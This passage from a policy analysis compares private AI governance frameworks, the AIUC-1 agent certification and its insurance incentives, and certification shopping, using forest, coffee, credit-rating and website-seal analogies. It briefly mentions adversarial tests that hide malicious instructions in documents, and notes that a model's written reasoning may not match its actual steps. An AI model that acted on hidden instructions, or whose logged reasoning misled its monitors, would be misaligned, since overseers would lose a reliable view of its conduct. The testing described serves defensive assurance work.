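A private framework can also fill a gap while standards bodies are still working. In March 2026 Databricks (2026) extended its security framework to AI agents, with separate chapters on the risks of servers and clients that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, so the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023, could not have mentioned it. Companies connecting agents to their databases in early 2026 needed advice sooner than a standards committee was likely to supply it. The EU's harmonised standards for the AI Act are also late.

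The slowness of standards committees is a less convincing reason for the general framework that Databricks published in 2025. Wells and Arikapudi justify it by saying there was "not a single, comprehensive guidance framework" for companies to use. But the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 had both been out for more than a year by then, and Databricks lists them as references. Read charitably, the complaint is that neither is a practical manual. That is fair, but waiting for the committees to finish would not have fixed that.

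If firms wrote their own frameworks mainly because standards committees are slow, they would retire them once a formal standard covered the same topics. Firms that kept their frameworks, or launched new ones afterwards, would have some other reason.

### Why firms don't simply help the committee

A firm that finds the committees slow could send them more experts. The following calculation, with invented figures, shows why it might not.

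Suppose ten consultancies of equal size compete, and one of them has $400,000 to spend, enough to pay two specialists for a year. If the specialists write a framework for the firm, it earns an extra $1 million in profit from advisory contracts, before subtracting their pay. If they join a standards committee instead, they help write a common standard that would make buyers more willing to use AI. The finished standard would be worth $6 million to the ten firms together, or $600,000 to each, including firms that didn't help write it. The committee has a 50 per cent chance of finishing the standard if the specialists don't join and a 75 per cent chance if they do.

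| Illustrative figures | Own framework | Committee work |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from advisory contracts | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Expected share of the standard's benefit | 50% of $600,000 = $300,000 | 75% of $600,000 = $450,000 |
| Cost of the specialists | −$400,000 | −$400,000 |
| Expected return to the firm | $900,000 | $50,000 |

The firm is $850,000 better off writing its own framework, but the ten firms together would gain more if it spent the money on committee work. Committee work raises the expected benefit by 25 per cent of $6 million, or $1.5 million. The private framework adds at most $1 million to the group's total, and less if some of the contracts would otherwise have gone to the other nine firms. But nine-tenths of the benefit from committee work goes to rivals, so a firm that counts only its own profit ignores most of it. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because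 each firm does best if the others do the shared work.

More generally, let *P* be the extra profit from the private framework, *B* the standard's benefit to the whole industry and *s* the firm's share of that benefit. Let *d* be the increase in the committee's chance of success if the firm takes part, and *V* anything the firm gains from having a seat on the committee. If both options cost the same, the private framework wins when

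*P* > *d* × *s* × *B* + *V*.

In the example, *V* is zero and the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.1 × $6 million, or $150,000. For committee work to pay as well as its own framework, the firm would need two-thirds of the industry's benefit, or the seat itself would have to be worth $850,000. A seat can be valuable because members see drafts early and can steer the text towards what their products already do.

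Very large firms often write their own frameworks and also take part in standards work, which is consistent with the formula. Microsoft, for example, has its own Responsible AI Standard and employs a director of standards for governance, risk and compliance and a national standards officer. Both employees advised Faveri and colleagues on their study of interoperability.

*P* may shrink as more firms follow the same reasoning. If all ten consultancies write frameworks to win clients from one another, most of the gains cancel out, but the firms still pay for ten frameworks. None of them will want to stop, because the only bidder without a framework could lose work. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, expect that market forces alone won't produce compatible rules, and the free-rider problem is one reason to agree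 with them. The calculation would be missing something important, such as professional pride, if small consultancies regularly sent their best people to committees despite having little to gain from a seat.

### When the law asks for one

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires some AI developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the framework, the developer must explain how it uses national and international standards, tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The developer must review the framework every year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

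SB 53 therefore fixes the topics and leaves most of the answers to the developer. Each company the law covers will have its own framework, even if it doesn't want to sell advice or impress a buyer. The law can't explain how the practice started, because Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but it can explain why a developer can no longer quietly drop its framework. If developers the law doesn't cover published and updated frameworks just as often, the legal duty would seem to make little difference. SB 53 doesn't explain KPMG's Trusted AI framework, since KPMG doesn't train models on the scale the law covers.

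### Different systems, different needs

A hospital checking a diagnostic tool and a company testing a driverless lorry face different dangers, and one list of controls may serve both badly. The standards that Schiff analysed include one for validating AI in healthcare (BS 30440), one for the operational safety of automated vehicles (PAS 1881) and a draft on protecting children when designing generative models (IEEE P3462). Schiff regards some of this variety as useful because it allows flexibility and makes standards relevant to particular sectors. All three come from standards bodies, but the same reasoning applies to private frameworks. For example, the Databricks extension for agents covers risks that don't arise with a bank's credit-scoring model, because that model can't call outside tools.

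Different needs don't always call for different frameworks. KPMG tells readers of its guide to choose controls according to whether they bought or built a system, what data it uses and how they have configured it. One document can serve many sectors if users can select from it this way, though a long list of controls also makes it easier to leave out the awkward ones. Different needs also can't explain why two frameworks cover the same users and systems. Deloitte, EY and PwC, the other Big Four networks, have their own general-purpose frameworks for responsible AI and compete with KPMG for many of the same large clients, so it's hard to see what difference in clients' needs would require four frameworks.

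### Near-copies and useful additions

If firms write frameworks to sell a complementary product or service, send a signal or keep up with fashion, they benefit from having their own whether or not the content is new. Their frameworks should therefore be near-copies with different headings. The same should be true if firms imitate one another or hope to forestall regulation, though in the latter case the copies should also be undemanding. If firms write their own because standards committees are slow or their needs differ, the frameworks should vary in useful ways, at least until a formal standard catches up. SB 53 should produce frameworks with matching tables of contents and different commitments, which outsiders can compare topic by topic.

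A single document can contain both promotion and new guidance. One way to separate them is to remove the firm's name and products and see what remains that the public frameworks don't already ask for. Little remains of KPMG's pillars, but some of its detailed controls do add something. The Databricks framework loses its product boxes but keeps its chapters on agents and their tools. Credo AI's use of AIUC-1 adds no new framework, which shows that a firm can sell governance software without creating another one.

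Faveri and colleagues observe that people writing new rules can depart from the existing ones, which may improve them but makes the overall set of rules more complicated, or repeat them, which keeps things simple but entrenches their mistakes. A consultancy that repeats NIST's list under its own headings has both drawbacks, because it adds another document for clients to read without correcting anything.

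Firms' motives are much harder to establish than the content of their frameworks, because most of the evidence comes from their own marketing, where they naturally give public-spirited reasons. Databricks says it wants to help every enterprise succeed, which may be sincere, but a company that only wanted to sell more software would say the same. The documents also fit several explanations at once. KPMG's list of controls, for example, could be a sales aid, a signal and a real help to a compliance officer. Internal planning papers or interviews with the people who approved the budgets would be better evidence. A change in the law would also provide better evidence. If California repealed SB 53, developers that kept updating their frameworks would show they had a reason other than the law to write them.

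## The argument that competing frameworks improve standards

If firms mostly write near-copies of the NIST framework, more frameworks mean more reading for everyone and little else. People who welcome the competition think that many authors are searching for good rules at once, and that the best rules will win. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nobody yet knows the best way to govern AI systems.
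2. Authors who work separately try more options than a single committee would.
3. Private authors revise their texts faster than public bodies do.
4. Users can tell a better framework from a worse one.
5. The better parts spread to other frameworks.

### What is still unknown, and who is looking

A sceptic can reply that much good practice is already known. Security specialists have long told companies to limit access, keep logs and plan for breaches, and companies do not need many different frameworks that repeat this advice.

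AI agents, however, raise questions that specialists haven't settled. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, published draft practices for financial institutions that use AI, including recording a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, objected to this practice. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* points out that a model's written reasoning may not match the steps it actually took, as an annex to the FSB's draft also acknowledges. AIUC would rather institutions log what the agent received, which tools it used, what permissions it had and what happened. Competition could help here, because different frameworks could require different records, and investigators could see after an accident which kind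 was more useful. Competition would help much less in deciding whether a company should name someone responsible for its AI.

Competing frameworks may offer few new ideas if their authors all start from the same documents. AIUC-1 draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and a list of common AI security risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. But authors who borrow the same list of risks can still disagree about how to check for them. For example, AIUC-1, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, requires testers to attack the agent.

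Potential rivals can also cooperate. KPMG has its own Trusted AI framework, but in August 2026 it obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its agents and agreed to join the consortium that helps shape the standard (KPMG, 2026). KPMG's help may improve AIUC-1, but KPMG will have less reason to develop a competing test.

### Revising every quarter

AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, and the changes can be substantial. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), from a company that sells AI security testing, reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large set of controls for voice agents. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is slower to revise its criteria for SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports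 that the AICPA is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027. AIUC will probably have revised AIUC-1 again before the AICPA finishes.

The AICPA is a private association, so private ownership alone doesn't make an organization quick to write standards. AIUC can decide for itself, while the AICPA consults its profession and the public.

Frequent revision also makes certificates harder to compare. Two suppliers may both hold AIUC-1 certificates although their auditors used different versions, and a buyer would have to read the change history, which AIUC publishes, to know what one supplier had to do that the other didn't. AIUC also recommended to the FSB that every assurance record state which version of the criteria the assessor used, which would largely solve the problem if buyers checked. But fast revision can add bad requirements as quickly as good ones, so it helps only if somebody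 notices the mistakes.

### The best of twenty frameworks

A simple model shows how much the benefit of competition depends on users' ability to recognise quality. Suppose each of *n* frameworks has a quality between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and the authors work independently. The chance that all *n* frameworks score below *x* is *xⁿ*, so the best of them has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1).

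| Number of frameworks | Buyers always pick the best | Buyers pick the best 40% of the time, otherwise at random | Buyers choose blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Buyers who choose blindly get an average quality of 0.50 however many frameworks there are. If buyers always recognise the best framework, going from one framework to five raises the average quality they get by 0.33, and the next fifteen add only 0.12.

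More choice can make buyers worse off. If a buyer picks the best of five frameworks 40 per cent of the time, but the best of twenty only 20 per cent of the time because there is too much to read, the average quality of the framework picked falls from 0.63 to 0.59. Copying also reduces the benefit of having more frameworks. If fifteen of the twenty copy the other five, the best averages 0.83, the same as if there were only five.

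The model leaves out who chooses the certificate. This is usually the supplier, and its customers see only the result. A supplier that wants an easy pass may choose the framework or assessor most likely to give one, a practice called certification shopping. Buyers can counter this only if they know which certificates are demanding and refuse the rest.

Defenders of competition can answer that not every buyer needs this knowledge. A few large banks with good security teams could study the frameworks and tell their suppliers which ones they accept, and smaller customers would benefit from the same certificates. This is plausible when large and small customers buy the same product, but less so when a small clinic buys a specialised agent that no bank has examined.

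### How rivals changed forest certification

Forest certification gives the argument some support. Environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. The American Forest & Paper Association, the US industry's trade body, responded in the mid-1990s with its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). European forest owners created another rival, now called PEFC, in 1999.

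*Governing Through Markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compares the politics of forest certification in Canada, the United States and Europe. The FSC began with demanding rules that left companies little discretion and gave environmental and social groups a formal share of power. The industry schemes used flexible rules and management procedures, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI.

The industry schemes then became more like the FSC in several ways. SFI at first relied on companies' self-reporting, but it introduced voluntary outside verification in 1998 and became an organisation separate from the trade association in 2007. Overdevest, in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010), attributes much of this kind of improvement to public comparison. Critics compared the schemes and showed where the industry's were weaker, which gave their sponsors a reason to strengthen them.

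Those comparisons mattered because large buyers had reputations to lose. After protests at its stores, the US retailer Home Depot announced in 1999 that it would prefer certified wood. A timber company could ignore an environmental group more easily than it could ignore Home Depot. The schemes improved under pressure from campaigners and retailers, who could compare them with the demanding example of the FSC. Competition between the schemes might have achieved little without that pressure.

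The FSC also compromised, relaxing its rules on how much of a product had to come from certified forests to carry its label. This made it easier for manufacturers to take part, and it may have been sensible, since a strict label protects few forests if few companies can use it. Still, the schemes became more alike partly because the FSC loosened its requirements.

Important differences remained. The FSC still divides its members' votes equally among economic, social and environmental chambers, while PEFC endorses separate national schemes. Environmental groups continued to complain that SFI gave companies too much discretion over logging. Because these histories mostly concern rules and political support, they are good evidence that competition can make written standards stricter, but much weaker evidence that it left forests in better condition.

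### Why coffee kept several standards

Coffee growers and roasters have had several sustainability labels to choose from, including Fairtrade, Rainforest Alliance, UTZ and the Common Code for the Coffee Community (4C). *The Emergence of a Standards Market* (Reinecke, Manning and von Hagen, 2012) found that the standards became more alike while the organizations behind them looked for ways to keep them distinct.

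Competing coffee standards converged on a broad idea of sustainability with social, environmental and economic parts, and on shared expectations of how a credible standards organisation should behave. Several of the organisations behind them worked through ISEAL, an association that publishes codes of good practice for writing and checking sustainability standards. The standards still differed in ways that helped them attract particular growers and roasters. Fairtrade guaranteed a minimum price, which UTZ and Rainforest Alliance did not, and 4C offered a basic entry level for mainstream producers.

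Campaigners again supplied some of the pressure. Starbucks agreed to sell Fairtrade coffee in 2000 after the activist group Global Exchange threatened protests at its cafés. But 4C set less strict requirements for growers than Fairtrade did and aimed to reach many more of them, so coffee standards did not simply become stricter. Whether 4C counts as an improvement depends on whether one cares more about the average farm or the best ones.

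Both industries had outside groups that compared the labels and embarrassed well-known brands. Few such groups exist for AI agents so far. A shopper can understand a photograph of a cleared forest, but only a specialist can easily see that one agent's safety test was weaker than another's.

### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC-1 is a good current test of the argument because it is private and fast, and AIUC claims to have found a better way to check agents. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it offered three linked products at the time: a standard, audits against it, and insurance for when an agent fails. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, says in Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025) that AIUC was the first to offer an AI standard precise enough to audit companies against. ISO/IEC 42001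 was already auditable, so the claim is fair only if he meant a standard for agents. Orrick is a law firm that helped develop AIUC-1.

The 15 July 2026 release has 51 active requirements in six areas. Some are optional, and which ones apply depends on what the agent does.

| Area | Active requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Stop one customer's data from reaching another |
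| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test resistance to malicious inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs at least every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Have outside experts test for invented answers at least every three months |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who must approve each kind of important change |
| Society | 2 | Implement or document safeguards against catastrophic misuse |

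Some requirements produce stronger evidence than others. An outside test of whether an agent misuses its tools produces direct evidence about the agent. In the society area, a company may "implement or document" its safeguards, so a good document might be enough. The reliability requirements oblige companies to prevent invented answers but set no maximum rate, so a buyer who needs an error rate has to look for it in the test report.

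### Who tests, who audits and who decides

A company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate first chooses which agent to submit. An outside auditor then checks its controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm that does this work, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC retests the agent every quarter.

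The tests draw on more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, meaning attempts to make the agent misbehave. Mindgard cautions that many are variations on the same attack, such as hiding a malicious instruction in a document instead of typing it directly. KPMG's agent, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 tests. According to CFO Dive, a KPMG representative said the tests revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many lesser vulnerabilities there were or who decided what counted as major.

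Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February 2026. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, received provisional accreditation in May. Sensiba, also provisional, lists BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other auditors. A provisional auditor has a witness audit under way and receives full accreditation once it completes that audit to AIUC's standards. BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells the audit of operational controls, alongside ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

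AIUC accredits these auditors itself. ANAB accredits Schellman's ISO/IEC 42001 work but didn't write that standard. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out this difference and notes that suppliers can choose both their auditor and the scope of the certificate. A supplier could certify a simple agent and sell a more powerful one under the same brand. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

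Mindgard found no published procedure for handling certified agents that fail a quarterly test. A failed retest would be some of the best evidence that the scheme can catch bad performance. If AIUC published how many agents failed, what they failed on and whether it suspended their certificates, buyers could judge the scheme much better than they could from a list of successes.

### A growing list of partners

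ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain the certificate. KPMG's announcement also names Intercom's agent Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the finance software company BlackLine joined them in November 2026. The consortium has also grown, from more than 60 security leaders in Schellman's February announcement to more than 250 in KPMG's August one.

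These numbers show that AIUC-1 is popular with suppliers and interests security teams, but not that customers compared it with an alternative and found it better. Mindgard describes AIUC-1 as the only published standard built for agents that includes both certification and adversarial testing, so customers don't yet have a close rival to compare it with. Mindgard expects NIST, ISO or an industry group to produce one.

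Other organisations, such as the Cloud Security Alliance and Credo AI, have added the whole of AIUC-1 to their own services. This distributes AIUC-1 more widely, but the argument predicts that competing standards will adopt each other's better parts. It would be stronger evidence if a competing standard adopted quarterly testing because AIUC's results had shown that it worked.

AIUC itself warned the FSB that relying on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If hundreds of companies trust the same set of scenarios, they will all miss the same untested attack. A second group of testers with different methods would help even if its tests were no better on average, because it would probably make different mistakes.

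### The offering with the accountants' institute

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance offering. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

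The two halves of the joint offering normally produce different documents. An independent accounting firm issues the SOC 2 report, using criteria that the AICPA writes. Sensiba tells prospective clients that for AIUC-1, an accredited auditor issues an audit report and AIUC then issues the certificate. If the joint offering keeps this division, the AICPA will not vouch for any particular agent. One firm could do both audits, since Schellman and several other AIUC-1 auditors are accounting firms.

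The combination should save suppliers some duplicated work and give buyers information about both the company's general controls and the agent's behaviour. It also gives a new private standard the backing of an established profession. That backing may reasonably give buyers some reassurance, but it isn't evidence that AIUC's tests predict failures.

### Does insurance keep the tester honest?

Kvist argues that insurance gives companies a financial reason to reduce risk, and that insurers have often helped to create effective standards. AIUC's supporters apply the same reasoning to AIUC. According to the notes to *AIUC-1*, a March 2026 podcast episode with AIUC's Rajiv Dattani and a representative of Schellman, insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the tester "skin in the game". If AIUC certifies a dangerous agent, the claims will cost it money. On this reading, AIUC has a better reason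 to be accurate than an ordinary auditor, who collects a fee and has no stake in later claims.

Zeltser instead compares the scheme to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC writes the rules, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it earns more when more agents pass. It also benefits from its requirement for outside testing every three months, because it does that testing.

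Which incentive is stronger depends on who pays the claims. Zeltser reports that the founders think AIUC would bear losses directly. According to Mindgard's more detailed account, AIUC is not a licensed insurer, and a partner such as Beazley, which operates in the Lloyd's market, issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC designs the policies, sets prices and earns commission, perhaps with an extra payment when claims are low. If Mindgard is right, AIUC loses some income when claims are high, but the insurer bears the main loss.

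Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC earns $50,000 for testing and certifying a doubtful agent, and the agent's owner then buys a policy for $100,000. If the agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $2 million claim, the expected claims are $200,000.

- If AIUC kept the premium and paid the claims, it would expect to lose $50,000 by certifying the agent.
- If AIUC earned a 20 per cent commission and the insurer paid the claims, it would gain $70,000. Even if a claim would cost it a $100,000 bonus, that reduces the expected gain by only $10,000.

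AIUC would refuse the agent under the first arrangement and be tempted to certify it under the second. The calculation leaves out AIUC's reputation and the chance that the insurer would end the partnership after heavy losses, either of which could easily outweigh $60,000. Unlike most buyers, the insurer also has the money and expertise to check AIUC's testing. The discipline may therefore come mostly from the insurer, and its strength depends on how closely the insurer checks that testing.

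Insurance has other gaps. Companies can obtain the certificate without buying a policy, and then a failure produces no claim. An insurer can also accept a risky agent and charge more for it, or exclude the most likely failures from the policy, so it needs to price the risk accurately but doesn't need the pass mark to be strict.

AIUC is fairly open about its interests. It told the FSB that it benefits commercially when companies use outside assurance, and that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also stressed the limits of certificates that cover only a provider's general governance. That point is fair, but it also favours AIUC-1 over ISO/IEC 42001.

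### What claims data could settle

Claims records could show whether certified agents cause fewer and smaller losses than similar uncertified ones. They could also show whether agents that did badly in AIUC's tests later led to more claims. If test results had no relationship to later losses, the test scenarios would be measuring the wrong things, regardless of how many AIUC used.

AIUC doesn't appear to have published any claims data, and the insurance policies are still too new to have produced much. If certification halved the share of agents that cause a claim each year from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, a study would need about 1,140 certified and 1,140 uncertified agents, each insured for a year, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Public announcements name far fewer certified companies than that.

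A simple comparison of certified and uncertified agents could also mislead. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, which would make certified agents look safer even if certification had no effect. Customers may also trust certified agents with more dangerous work, which would make them look less safe. Researchers would need to know what each agent was allowed to do and how heavily its customers used it. Insurers collect some of this information to set their prices.

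Insurers would also have to describe failures in the same way. AIUC asked the FSB to encourage a common minimum classification of AI incidents and near misses, covering the source of the failure, its consequences and the control that prevented or limited the loss. Recording the control would be especially useful for improving standards, because the people who write them could see which requirements had helped and which had only produced paperwork. Claims data would still leave out harm to people who never complain or can't prove what happened, such as a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejects. But for losses that do reach an insurer, publishing results by framework would give buyers a reason to prefer one certificate over another.

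## The argument that competing frameworks weaken standards

Until someone publishes results of that kind, a supplier may do best by looking for the easiest certificate. The argument that competition weakens standards has three premises: the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor, its customers see the certificate but not how strict the assessment was, and a lenient scheme is cheaper to pass because the company has fewer problems to fix. The conclusion is that companies drift towards lenient schemes, which gain business while strict ones lose it.

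If all four premises hold, a strict scheme must relax its rules or lose suppliers, and each new framework gives suppliers another scheme that might pass them. Few people deny that suppliers usually choose the scheme and pay for it. The main disagreement is whether customers can tell how strict a scheme is, because a pass from one that everyone knows is lenient has little value.

### Hidden quality and friendly judges

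George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Suppose half the used cars on sale are worth $10,000 to buyers and half are worth $4,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay at most the average, $7,000. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car therefore keep it. Buyers then realise that only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $4,000.

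A certificate can show buyers which cars are good, but buyers can't see how hard the certificate is to get. Suppose a strict assessment costs a supplier $60,000, including staff time, and a lenient one costs $20,000. If customers trust both certificates equally, even a supplier with an excellent product saves $40,000 by choosing the lenient one. The strict scheme then loses good suppliers as well as bad ones.

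Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, analyse the search for a friendly certifier. In their model, the owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, the certifier studies the offering, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Some certifiers sympathise more with owners, and others care more about quality for users. A friendly certifier demands fewer concessions from the owner, but its approval persuades fewer users. An owner with a strong product can therefore use a friendly certifier, while an owner with a weak one needs a tougher certifier to convince users.

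Real standards bodies seem to follow this pattern. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found that bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them and tended to handle better standards. A lenient forum therefore does not always indicate a weak product. However, the argument against competition assumes that users don't know which way each certifier leans, as they do in the model.

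Lerner and Tirole also find that an owner with a limited choice of certifiers has to concede more to users than it would like, so a wider choice can leave users with less. In their model, regulation can't improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and partial regulation makes society worse off when the standard is attractive, so they don't conclude that governments should step in. Farhi, Tirole and Lerner (2005) write in *Certifying new technologies* that a certifier is effective only if it gives enough weight to users' interests, but closeness to users may put off the sponsors who bring it business.

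Credit ratings are the closest financial comparison, since bond issuers generally pay for their own ratings. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) shows that ratings can be too high on average even if every agency is honest. If three agencies rate a bond and the issuer publishes only the highest rating, investors see the one with the most favourable error. The issuer gains little from this choice when the bond is simple, because the agencies nearly agree, but gains more when the bond is complex and their ratings differ more. An AI agent that uses many tools is probably more like a complex bond.

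*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models rating agencies that may understate risk to win business, and investors who take ratings at face value. In the model, investors fare worse with two agencies than with one because issuers can shop for the better rating, although this comparison assumes that agencies follow the same rating policy in both cases. The paper also predicts more inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to damage an agency's reputation. AI companies are selling agents in something like a boom, so certifiers may also be tempted to understate risk. The model's remedy is to require both that issuers pay before an agency proposes a rating and that agencies disclose every rating they produce.

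### Five tries at a certificate

Certification shopping can make certificates less reliable, because an unsound firm can keep applying until it passes. Suppose half of all firms are sound and always pass, and an unsound firm has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one assessment. If each firm tries only once, 60 of every 100 firms are certified, of which 50 are sound and 10 are unsound. A customer who sees a certificate can then be 83 per cent sure (50/60) that the firm is sound.

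If unsound firms can instead try up to five assessors whose mistakes are independent, and show customers only the pass, the chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so 67 per cent of unsound firms get a certificate. The share of certified firms that are sound falls to 60 per cent, not much better than a coin toss. No assessor in this example is corrupt or careless, and each still rejects four out of five unsound firms.

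If *q* is the chance that an unsound firm eventually gets a certificate, the share of certified firms that are sound is 1/(1 + *q*). The table shows how this share changes with the assumptions.

| What unsound firms can do | Chance of a certificate (*q*) | Certified firms that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Try once | 20% | 83% |
| Try up to twice | 36% | 74% |
| Try up to five times | 67% | 60% |
| Try up to ten times | 89% | 53% |
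| Try five assessors who always agree with one another | 20% | 83% |
| Try five assessors who all agree about half of the firms and judge the rest independently | 44% | 70% |
| Try once, with an assessor known to pass 60% of unsound firms | 60% | 63% |
| Try up to five times, when customers demand two passes | 26% | 79% |

An unsound firm can pass with fewer attempts if it knows which assessors are lenient. Suppose four assessors each pass 10 per cent of unsound firms and a fifth passes 60 per cent, so that the average is still 20 per cent. A firm that goes straight to the fifth does nearly as well in one try as a firm that tries five assessors blindly. Consultants who prepare many companies for certification are likely to learn which assessors are lenient sooner than customers do.

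If assessors always agree, a firm that fails one assessment will fail them all, so it cannot gain by shopping around. But the assessors also share blind spots, so a second assessment gives the customer no new information. If customers required passes from two independent assessors and allowed no retries, 96 per cent of certified firms would be sound, compared with 83 per cent if the assessors always agreed. Independent assessors therefore make certification more reliable when customers decide how many passes to require, but less reliable when suppliers decide how many times to try.

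Publishing refusals would remove most of the benefit of shopping around for a certifier. If sound firms always passed, a single refusal would prove a firm unsound, and it would gain nothing by trying again. Assessors sometimes fail sound firms by mistake, but a published refusal would still be informative. Suppose half of firms are sound, sound firms pass 90 per cent of the time, unsound firms pass 20 per cent of the time, and every refused firm tries once more. A firm that passed the first time is then 82 per cent likely to be sound, compared with 36 per cent for one that passed after a refusal. Because careful firms could be refused by mistake, they would have some reason to avoid a certifier that published refusals, and a certifier that was alone in doing so might lose applicants. Requiring all certifiers to publish refusals would avoid that problem, but the rule would also have to cover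 abandoned applications, or firms would withdraw just before the verdict.

Cost also limits shopping. If each assessment costs $30,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, another try is worthwhile only if the certificate is worth more than $150,000 to the firm. Faster and cheaper assessments lower that figure. In other work, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole analyse certifiers that give up some accuracy for a quick turnaround. A supplier planning several tries would prefer such certifiers.

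### Website seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the calculation, every sound firm has a certificate, so a certificate can become nearly worthless but never a bad sign. But if sound firms don't bother to apply, customers may do better to avoid certified firms. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether this had happened with the seals that websites display to reassure visitors.

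The study covered about half a million of the most popular websites, as measured by traffic data from a large US internet provider. Edelman compared the member lists of two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. A site could get an unfavourable rating for sending too much email or distributing spyware, for example.

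| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites that had forms or downloads. He made this second comparison because certified sites might do worse simply by being more complicated, with more forms and downloads that can fail a test.

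BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely and required them to join a local Better Business Bureau, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports. But the evidence that BBBOnLine's seal was a good sign is weak. The difference between its members and other sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate was in the opposite direction and also not significant.

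TRUSTe's membership seems to have worsened over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures cover all members, not only the popular sites. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so had to assume that sites had not changed. One possible explanation for the trend is that respectable early members give a seal a good name, worse sites then profit from it, and customers are slow to notice.

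TRUSTe had little record of catching bad members itself. Edelman reports that it revoked two certifications in ten years, and that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before certification. Even if true, these claims don't answer the criticism, because they don't show whether TRUSTe turned away the worst applicants or whether the changes made sites safer.

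A stronger objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned privacy policies, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman argues that visitors read a seal as a general sign of good conduct. That is probably right, but it means the study measures sites against visitors' expectations more than against what TRUSTe promised. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

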